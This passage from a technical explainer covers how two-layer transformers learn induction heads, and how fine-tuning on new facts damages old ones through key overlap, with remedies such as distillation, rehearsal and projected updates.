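When Bietti and colleagues put the feed-forward matrix W_F back and trained on every token, the model learned the fixed Shakespeare pairs before the induction head formed. W_F can learn these pairs from the current token alone, which it receives directly. W_O^2 at first receives the answer mixed with the rest of the sequence, which in the theorem's setting makes its first write 256 times weaker than it would be with a clean input. The key matrices can be learned only after W_O^2.

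The recall of W_O^2 also rose early in these runs, but predictions from context improved only slightly until the recall of the key matrices rose too. Learning the global pairs first may help the model learn the head, because most of the remaining loss then comes from triggers. Later, the probe results for W_O^2 and W_F got slightly worse, possibly because W_F had begun to use the head's output.

### How the triggers affect the speed

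The model learned the induction head more slowly when sequences had fewer triggers, when the triggers were rare instead of common, or when they were random instead of fixed. Bietti and colleagues used the recall probes to suggest which matrix was responsible for each slowdown.

W_O^2 was learned slowly when triggers were fewer or rarer, because there were fewer output tokens to learn from. Every later stage depends on this matrix. The rare-trigger test used the sixth to tenth most common characters as triggers, so even moderate rarity had a visible effect.

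The key matrices were learned slowly when the triggers were random. W_K^2 needs to store only five pairs if the triggers are always the same five characters, but if any character can be a trigger, it needs a pair for each one, and each pair gets fewer training examples. The probes exaggerate this difference somewhat, because for fixed triggers the W_K^2 probe tests only those five characters.

The choice of output tokens also matters. In one comparison, a model trained on outputs that followed the Shakespeare pair frequencies was less accurate when it had to copy unusual outputs, while a model trained on uniformly random outputs did well on both typical and unusual ones. W_F can often predict a typical Shakespeare successor without the head, which probably leaves a weaker gradient for W_O^2 and W_K^2. The recall of W_K^1 was about the same in both models.

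### Tests in other settings

Other papers from 2024 trained two-layer models on related tasks. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues) generated each sequence from its own Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. The model has to estimate these probabilities by counting what followed the current token earlier in the sequence. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee) let each token depend on one earlier position, which need not be the previous one. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues) let each token depend on several earlier ones.

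The fourth, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, used images. The model sees two labelled images from different classes, then must label a third image from one of those classes. The labels change from sequence to sequence, so the model has to copy the right one from the context.

| Work | What trained together | Order | Agreement with top-down learning |
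|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues | Both attention layers | Second layer first in a minimal model, less clearly in transformers | Yes, for the two attention layers |
| Nichani and colleagues | One layer at a time in the proof | First layer, then second | Not a test, since the proof fixes the order |
| Chen and colleagues | One part at a time in the proof, all parts in one experiment | Feed-forward layer, first attention layer, then second in the proof | Not a test, since much of the second layer is fixed |
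| Singh and colleagues | All parts, or all except those held at their ideal behaviour | Three interacting parts with no fixed order | Partly: the parts depend on one another |

#### Second layer first in Markov chains

The minimal model of Edelman and colleagues has one matrix for the second layer's matching and one weight for each distance that the first layer can look back. All entries start out equal. For chains with two states, the first gradient step raises the matrix entries that match a token with itself about four times as much as the others. But in the first layer, the gradient at that step is largest for the current token's weight and falls with distance. The previous token's weight becomes the largest only after the second step.

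The calculation also predicts that the first layer will temporarily favour looking back three or five tokens, even though only looking back one token is useful. Roughly, the correlation between tokens m steps apart in a two-state chain is λ^m, where λ varies from chain to chain and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The benefit of looking back m steps depends on the average of λ^(m+1), where positive and negative values cancel when m is even but not when m is odd. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in trained transformers shortly before the loss dropped. This pattern is better evidence for the mechanism than the final weights alone.

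The transformers also spent a long time on a simpler strategy, predicting each token by how often it had appeared in the sequence. A model can do roughly this when it can copy tokens but can't yet match them. This strategy also delays the full solution. Transformers trained on chains that made these frequencies uninformative learned faster and skipped the long plateau, even when tested on the original chains. The minimal model fixes the output, so it can't show whether W_O^2 would be learned before both key matrices. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the study also assumes unlimited data.

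#### Why the first layer can sometimes lead

Nichani and colleagues prove that the first layer can learn before the second, the reverse of the top-down order, when the second layer already matches each token with itself at the start of training. They initialize the second layer as a small multiple β_0 of the identity matrix and fix the output matrix at its correct form.

With this start, the first layer's gradient is β_0 times a measure of how much information each earlier position carries about the current token, so it would be zero if β_0 were zero. The position that the token directly depends on carries the most, because information can only be lost along a chain of dependencies. The first layer therefore learns to attend there. The proof begins with a correct but weak second layer, which is close to the situation before the third step of Bietti and colleagues.

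The proof covers the opposite regime, where sequences are much longer than the vocabulary size. Nichani and colleagues describe the earlier three-step argument as heuristic, while their result follows many steps and guarantees a loss close to the minimum. Their guarantee is stronger but depends on a more favourable starting point.

Chen and colleagues also fix much of the second layer. It compares two sets of features by their inner product, and training changes only a single number that sets how sharply it attends. Their proof trains three parts in turn:

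1. The feed-forward layer selects which earlier tokens to use. The share of the correct set approaches one exponentially fast.
2. Each relevant head in the first attention layer concentrates on one of those tokens, at a polynomial rate.
3. The second attention layer becomes sharper, at a logarithmic rate in the end.

Chen and colleagues argue that such different speeds should produce the same stages in joint training. In the staged experiment, however, the starting values already supplied part of the attention pattern, since each head began with about 91% of its attention on its assigned position.

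When all parts were trained together, the feed-forward layer first favoured the wrong pair of earlier tokens, the second and third back instead of the first and second. The correct pair later took over and the loss fell sharply, but its share levelled off at about 0.6 instead of approaching one. The run shows that joint training can reach the right solution without simply repeating the stages of the proof.

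### Clamping parts of the head

Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on their image task and saw a long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss. On the plateau, the model gave equal probability to the two labels in the context and was right half the time. After the drop, it was right 99.99% of the time.

To find the cause, they used a method they call clamping. Freezing holds a matrix at its random start, whereas clamping makes part of the network behave ideally from the first step while the rest trains normally. They applied it to a model with a single active head in the second layer:

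| Clamped part | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Plateau and a similar drop |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Closer to a smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Smooth decline |

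They conclude that three parts interact: one copies the previous token in the first layer, one does the matching in the second layer, and one copies the label to the output. These correspond roughly to W_K^1, W_K^2 and W_O^2, except that the first and last also include matrices that Bietti and colleagues froze.

Consistent with this division, more image classes slowed the matching but not the copying, and more possible labels slowed the copying but not the matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could therefore delay the formation of induction heads in language models.

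The plateau resembles the state after the first of the three gradient steps, in which the model can copy tokens from the context but can't choose between them. This would fit a top-down order, but it doesn't prove that the second layer learned to copy before it learned to match. When Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's direct contribution to the output, early predictions got worse, so first-layer heads produced part of the behaviour seen at the plateau themselves.

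### Three explanations of a sudden drop

Three different mechanisms can delay an induction head. A matrix may be unable to learn until it receives a signal from another layer, all the parts may be growing from small values, or the relevant examples may be rare.

A matrix's learning is delayed because another matrix points in the wrong direction. In the freezing experiments, W_O^2 had random starting values, so it produced an output signal with no information about the correct pairs. The key matrices learned nothing useful from this signal in 300 steps. Making the random matrix larger would strengthen their gradient without making it more informative.

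Slow growth can occur even if every part already points in the right direction. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with three vectors whose product has to match a target. In a version with single numbers, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and under gradient flow

da/dt = bc(1 − abc)

with matching equations for b and c. If all three numbers are small, each one's gradient is smaller still. The table shows what happens when some of the numbers start at their final value of 1 and the rest start at 0.01 or 0.001.

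| Numbers left to learn | Time to half the target, from 0.01 | Time from 10% to 90% of the target, from 0.01 | Time to half the target, from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 99 | 2.0 | 999 |

When three numbers are left to learn, training spends nearly all its time on a plateau, although the rise is no slower than with one. Holding one number fixed shortens the plateau, and holding two fixed removes it, much as clamping did. But clamping makes a part correct and strong at the same time, so it can't distinguish slow growth from waiting.

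The initial size of the weights is a better test. Yüksel and colleagues found that smaller initial attention weights slowed learning, as the growth account predicts. Singh and colleagues also trained each of their eight second-layer heads alone, starting from the same initial network. Every head eventually solved the task, but the loss dropped at different times. The heads differed only in their initial weights, so the size or direction of those weights clearly influences the timing.

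In the one-matrix model, rare data alone doesn't produce a plateau and a sudden drop for a single pair. Making a pair ten times rarer slows its whole learning curve tenfold, but its margin still starts rising at once. Rarity isn't necessary for a plateau either, since one occurs in the image task, where every sequence requires the model to copy a label.

Rarity can still make an existing plateau much longer. If rare triggers slow the learning of W_O^2, both key matrices receive a useful signal later. Singh and colleagues note that large language models also tend to form induction heads around the time of a marked drop in their loss, and all three causes could contribute in those models. Separate experiments could estimate the effect of each. Starting W_O^2 with a weak copy of the correct pairs would reduce the wait, larger initial weights would shorten the growth phase, and adding more repeated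 pairs to the text would show how much of the delay comes from rarity.

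## How writing new facts damages old ones

In the one-matrix model so far, every association stays in the training data. If a write for one input lowers another's margin, the second input's gradient grows, and later steps repair some of the damage. But developers usually train language models in stages. After pretraining on a large corpus, they fine-tune the model on a smaller dataset, which may contain new facts and leave out most of the old ones. An old fact missing from that dataset gets no more writes of its own, so nothing repairs the damage from new writes. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

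### The change in an old score

Suppose the model trains on a new input n with answer a. One gradient step adds η (u_a − ū_n) e_n^T to the matrix, where ū_n is the average predicted value for n. Each score of an old input o then changes as follows:

change in the score of y for o = η × u_y^T (u_a − ū_n) × e_n^T e_o

The middle factor, the answer term, shrinks through saturation as the model learns the new fact. The last factor, the key overlap, determines which old facts are disturbed by writing the new one. The strength of the old fact is not a factor, so a weak old fact gets the same push as a strong one even though its margin is smaller.

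For example, suppose the matrix stores only the fact that Milan is in Italy, with a margin of 2, and now has to learn that Bergadena, an invented town, is in Greece. Italy and Greece are the only possible answers, and the two keys have length one and overlap ρ. As with two competing tokens, each write that raises the new margin lowers the old one by ρ times as much, so at any point in training

old margin = 2 − ρ × (total rise in the new margin)

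The model forgets the fact about Milan once the new margin has risen by 2/ρ. With ρ = 0.5, the model initially places Bergadena in Italy, so the new margin starts at −1. The table compares this case with an orthogonal key, for η = 1.

| Writes | New margin, overlap 0.5 | Old margin, overlap 0.5 | New margin, orthogonal key | Old margin, orthogonal key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
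| 1 | 0.46 | 1.27 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.38 | 2.36 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.96 | 0.02 | 3.02 | 2.00 |
| 11 | 3.06 | −0.03 | 3.12 | 2.00 |

With the overlapping key, the model answers the new question correctly after one write but forgets Milan at the eleventh write. Nearly two-thirds of the damage comes after the first write, because gradient descent keeps increasing the new margin to lower the cross-entropy loss. The learning rate doesn't appear in the relation between the old and new margins, so a smaller rate takes more steps to bring the new margin to 3 but does the same damage by then.

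The total damage from writing many new facts depends on how varied their answers are. If the answers vary widely, the writes push the output for an old input in different directions and partly cancel, so their combined effect grows roughly as the square root of the number of facts. If the answers all belong to one group, the pushes towards that group add up.

### New facts in a fine-tuned language model

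In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this damage in the 1.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen 2.5. They asked the model each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

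In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93%. As it learned the unknown facts, held-out accuracy fell to 78%. When the training data contained only known facts, held-out accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the loss rather than fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ended 11 to 12 points less accurate than when trained on known facts alone.

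To test the role of key overlap, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each a real country. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In two intermediate sets, they replaced one or two pieces of a name-like key with identifier fragments. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for each set were to its vectors for real cities. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 facts from each set.

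| Invented keys | Average cosine similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million new facts, the model's score on old facts fell by 39 points when the new keys resembled names. With random identifiers as keys, it fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale, although the model learned all the new facts in both cases. Replacing the countries with invented names or random labels hardly changed these results, so the damage depended mainly on the keys.

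### Estimating the risk to one fact

Kaplan and colleagues derive a formula for the probability of forgetting an old fact with margin m:

P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) ), where S = Σ_j ρ_j²

Here ρ_j is the overlap between the old key and the j-th new key, d is the embedding dimension, and g is an unspecified decreasing function. The values are random vectors, so each new fact changes the old scores by a random amount of typical size ηρ_j/√d. These changes are independent, so their variances add, which gives the square root of S. Quadrupling the number of new facts therefore has the same effect as doubling every overlap.

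The formula also predicts that weakly stored facts are at greater risk, which matches the data. Accuracy on held-out facts that the model had answered correctly only some of the time fell from 64% before fine-tuning to 43%, a drop of 21 points, compared with about 13 points for the reliably known ones.

The derivation relies on several approximations:

- Each new fact gets a single write, so η really stands for the total amount written.
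- The keys stay fixed. In the experiments, the vectors for held-out places moved by about 5% in cosine distance with random identifiers and 11% with name-like keys.
- All new answers differ from one another and from the old answer, whereas the experiments reuse the same countries many times.
- The random changes follow a normal distribution, and any systematic push towards particular answers is small enough to ignore.

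Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting. It predicts this well when the number of facts is fixed, but not always when the number varies. If the measured similarities are the key overlaps, a million random identifiers give an S of at least 200,000, while 10,000 name-like keys can't give more than 10,000. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the names. To match the results, the identifiers' effective overlap would have to be less than a tenth of the names'. One possible reason is that much of the measured similarity comes from a component common to all the keys. The countries were roughly balanced, so writes along that component would mostly cancel.

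### Lack of room and the habit of answering

A shortage of capacity seems unlikely to explain the forgetting, because any million new facts should then cause similar damage, and the random identifiers did not. The new facts also contained little information compared with the model's estimated capacity. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes 7.6 bits, so a million such facts need about 8 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for transformers, which would give this model a capacity of 3 to 6 billion bits. Pretraining may have used up much of that capacity, but the random identifiers should then have caused similar forgetting.

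Capacity does matter when a model is nearly full. Marek and colleagues trained transformers with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on about 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. The two findings are compatible, since overlap can damage old facts even when a model has spare capacity, while a full model has to overwrite something.

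Another explanation is that fine-tuning always rewards an answer, which teaches the model to guess when it doesn't know. This may contribute to hallucination in general, but it would apply to any unknown facts, whatever their names look like, so it can't explain why name-like keys cause a 39-point drop and random identifiers a drop of at most 4 points.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) study the case where all the new answers belong to one group. They trained an eight-layer transformer without feed-forward layers on the biographies of two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as employer or birthplace, group A's answers came from one half of the possible values and group B's from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

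Recall of A's facts fell to 12%, partly recovered, and then slowly declined to 29% by step 1,200. It recovered even though the fine-tuning data contained no facts about A. In a version with feed-forward layers, recall of A's facts fell to 53%, recovered to 93%, and later declined to 75%. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly from the start.

A smaller model reproduces the collapse and recovery. Fact i has the key

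k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) r_i

where μ is a vector that all facts share and r_i is random. Any two keys therefore overlap by about α. The first matrix turns a key into a hidden vector, a normalisation step rescales that vector to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the result into scores. In most runs, α is 0.5, and each group contains 128 facts. Training on the new facts then affects group A in four stages:

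1. All the new answers lie in B's half, but the model initially spreads its guesses over both halves. The errors on the new facts therefore share a component that favours B's half. Because every pair of keys overlaps, this component moves all of A's hidden vectors in the same direction, and B's answers begin to outscore the correct ones.
2. Normalisation fixes the length of each hidden vector, so a larger common shift leaves less room for the part that identifies the individual fact. At first this also lowers the loss on the new facts, whose individual parts still point to wrong answers, and the shift keeps growing.
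3. Once the individual parts of the new facts point to the right answers, the shift gets in their way. Training reduces it, and A's facts become readable again.
4. The writes also contain parts specific to each new fact, which disturb each old fact differently. Nothing reverses these changes, so they accumulate and cause the slow erosion.

The common component enters every hidden vector with weight α, while each new fact's own error enters that fact's vector with weight 1/n, where n is the number of new facts. With α = 0.5 and n = 128, the first weight is 64 times the second, which explains why the collapse happens long before the model has learned the new facts.

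### The shift equation

Palit and colleagues track the length s of the common shift. Under gradient flow it follows approximately

ds/dt = α √d σ (σ γ_shared − s γ_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where σ is the length of the individual part of a new fact's hidden vector. The two γ terms measure how far a direction favours the correct new answer over the model's current average prediction. γ_shared is for the shared direction, and γ_own is for the individual part, averaged over the new facts.

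The shift s starts at zero and γ_shared starts positive, so the shift grows. γ_shared soon drops to nearly zero, because the shared direction can select B's half of the answers but can't distinguish between the answers within it. By then γ_own is negative, since the individual parts still favour wrong answers, and the term −s γ_own keeps the shift growing. When γ_own becomes positive, the same term pulls the shift back towards σγ_shared/γ_own. Both γ terms fade as the errors on the new facts disappear, so the shift may stop before fully reversing.

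Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = α γ_shared, which has no term to reverse the shift. In the simulations without normalisation, group A collapsed and never recovered. The same happened when ReLU, a standard nonlinear function, replaced the normalisation. Reducing α made the collapse slower and shallower until only gradual forgetting remained. Drawing the new answers from both halves also left only gradual forgetting.

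A more exact version of the equation, which lets s and σ differ between new facts, matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range. The calculation took the γ terms from the training run, so it confirms what drives the shift but doesn't predict when the model will learn the new facts.

### Tests by removing the shift

If the shift only hides A's facts, the model should still rank the correct answer above A's other answers. When recall was lowest, the small model recalled 17% of A's facts, but it still ranked the correct answer above A's other answers for 93% of all A's facts. In the transformer without feed-forward layers, the figures were 12% and 86%.

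Palit and colleagues then removed the part of the first matrix's change that acts on the shared vector μ. This raised recall in the small model from 17% to 100% at the lowest point of the collapse, and from 55% to 91% after about 1,000 steps. In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the scores of A's facts for the same attribute removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. About 84% of the shift came from the value and output matrices and 11% from the query and key matrices, so fine-tuning changed what the model wrote about each person more than where it attended.

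The timing also fits the equation. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the bottom of the transformer's collapse from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned 36% to 44% of the new facts by then. With 125 new people instead of 500, it had learned 89%. In all these variations, the shift in the small model peaked when γ_own became positive.

Palit and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on new facts and tracked 422 old ones, 87% of which it recalled before fine-tuning. One set of new facts was about invented people with randomly assigned employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages, and the other was about real products and their manufacturers. At several points in training, they took each matrix's total change since fine-tuning began and removed the outer product with the largest singular value. This component accounted for about 15% of the squared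 norm of a typical change.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after removal | New facts recalled | New facts after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random direction of the same size changed nothing. The edit also did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. On the real products, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones. In the ordinary run, the model recalled 72% of the old facts when it first reached 66% on the new ones.

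Old facts partly recovered without any edit when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they were about real products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name is a clue to the type of company that makes it, so the shared direction remains useful and training does not remove it. The two datasets also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model, so this explanation is tentative.

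### Erased, outvoted and hidden facts

A wrong answer can mean that the matrix no longer stores the fact, that a competing answer now scores higher, or that a general shift is masking the fact.

In the Bergadena example, the fact about Milan is outvoted. Its original write is still in the matrix, so a lookup using only the part of Milan's key orthogonal to Bergadena's would still return Italy. At the bottom of the collapse, most of A's facts are hidden, since a single correction, made without knowing any of the answers, restores them together. A fact is erased if nothing in the weights favours its answer over the alternatives. The erosion in the experiments may involve both outvoted and erased facts. When the small model got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the closest key about twice as often as the answer of a random new fact. We would expect this if overlapping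 writes outvote old facts one by one.

Some researchers argue that a linear layer never erases anything. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write a trained layer as its initial matrix plus the sum of all its past writes:

W = W_0 + Σ_t ε_t x_t^T

Here x_t is the layer's input at training example t, and ε_t is the error signal multiplied by the learning rate, with its sign reversed. The layer's output for a new input x is W_0 x plus the sum of all past ε_t, each weighted by the overlap x_t^T x. A system that stores every pair (x_t, ε_t) can compute the same output, and Irie and colleagues remark that such a system forgets nothing. Gershman and colleagues extend the claim to linear layers themselves, which they say "never 'forget'" but may lose access to what they have stored.

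The claim is true of the list of writes but not of the matrix, which stores only their sum. For example, a delta-rule write that fully replaces Kyoto with Tokyo changes the matrix from u_Kyoto e_Japan^T to u_Tokyo e_Japan^T, which is what it would contain if it had never stored Kyoto. The list still contains both writes, but no method could recover the first from the matrix alone.

The list is also far larger than the matrix. In one network that Irie and colleagues trained, a layer with 640,000 weights received 384,000 training inputs. Its list would contain about 614 million numbers, 960 times as many as the matrix. The researchers describe the weights as a lossy compression of the training experience.

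In one experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits with 97% accuracy, but after further training on pictures of clothing, its accuracy on digits fell to 45%. The researchers point out that ignoring the weight updates from the clothing training would restore the earlier accuracy, but this requires a separate record of those updates or a copy of the earlier weights. In a similar test by Gershman and colleagues, accuracy on the first task fell from about 99% to 9%. They restored accuracy without retraining by amplifying the updates from the first task, which was possible only because they had kept a record of them.

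The edits by Palit and colleagues need the weights from before fine-tuning, though not a list of writes. Anyone who has those weights could use them to answer the old questions. The partial recovery during ordinary training is stronger evidence that the current weights still held the facts, because that training used neither the old data nor the old weights.

### Which part of the damage each remedy reduces

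Lowering the learning rate makes each write smaller but requires more of them. In small language models, Marek and colleagues found that lower fine-tuning rates reduced forgetting, though each further reduction helped less. At low rates, halving the rate simply doubled the number of steps, as in the Bergadena example. High rates do extra harm that gradient flow doesn't capture, including a deeper collapse in Palit and colleagues' transformer.

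Other remedies limit which weights can change, how far they can move, or how much the outputs can change. Kaplan and colleagues compared several of them on their 16,000 facts:

| Method | What it limits | Held-out facts recalled | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Training only attention | Writes to feed-forward layers | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Weight decay | Size of the weights | 80.4% | 90.9% |
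| Penalty on distance from earlier weights | Size of the total change | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Changes to weights that matter most for known facts | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | Rank of the change | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | Changes in the output probabilities | 90.8% | 93.4% |

#### Freezing layers

Freezing the feed-forward layers protected the old facts because it prevented the model from storing new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers gave almost the same result as training the whole model. Kaplan and colleagues also tried several smaller sets of matrices and generally found that the more new facts a model learned, the more old ones it forgot. In the two larger models, they had to restrict training to a single attention matrix per layer to get the same protection.

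Freezing is therefore most useful when a task requires the model to use facts it already has. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) kept a feed-forward store of facts fixed and trained only the attention layer to identify the relevant relation from the prompt. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy.

#### Distillation

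In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model on known facts for one pass so that it learned the question format, then saved the copy. For the rest of training, they penalized the model for moving its output probabilities away from the teacher's. Held-out accuracy fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 under ordinary fine-tuning.

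The distillation penalty limits the answer term's effect on the scores. A penalty on the weights, by contrast, treats all changes of the same size alike, whether or not they affect the answers to old questions. In a test with 10,000 name-like keys, distilling only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced forgetting from about 10 points to 3. Distilling 76 random tokens instead gave no benefit, so the protection came from preserving the ranking among plausible answers.

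The method also worked on 15,000 general instruction-following examples. Compared with the best value in any run, final held-out accuracy was 7.4 points lower with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 lower with self-distillation and 0.9 lower when training only attention. Each accuracy figure comes from only 229 questions, so the 0.8-point difference between self-distillation and attention-only training means little.

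#### Rehearsal

Rehearsal puts old facts back into the training data, so their gradients again counteract updates that would damage them. It doesn't require the original data, because a language model can generate similar text. Marek and colleagues prompted a model with only the start-of-text marker, saved what it wrote, and penalised changes to its predictions on that text during fine-tuning. In a 205-million-parameter model trained on general web text and then on mathematics, this reduced forgetting about as much as replaying real pretraining data did. It also nearly eliminated forgetting when a one-billion-parameter Llama model learned a hardware description language, and it allowed higher learning rates.

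Rehearsing a few facts doesn't fully protect the others. When Palit and colleagues replayed 16 of A's 128 facts in the small model, the lowest recall of the remaining facts during the collapse rose from 17% to 50%, but their final recall rose only from 54% to 62%. The replayed facts counteract the common shift, which affects all of A, but each one has little influence on the specific writes that damage the others. Kaplan and colleagues also included 8,000 known facts in their ordinary fine-tuning runs, and the held-out facts still lost 15 points.

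#### Projected updates

In the small model, Palit and colleagues projected out the shared part of the key overlap by deleting the component along μ from each update to the first matrix. The collapse disappeared, and the model still learned the new facts. After 5,000 steps, however, it recalled 45% of A's facts, compared with 51% without the projection. The erosion comes from the many small overlaps between individual keys, which remain after the shared direction is removed.
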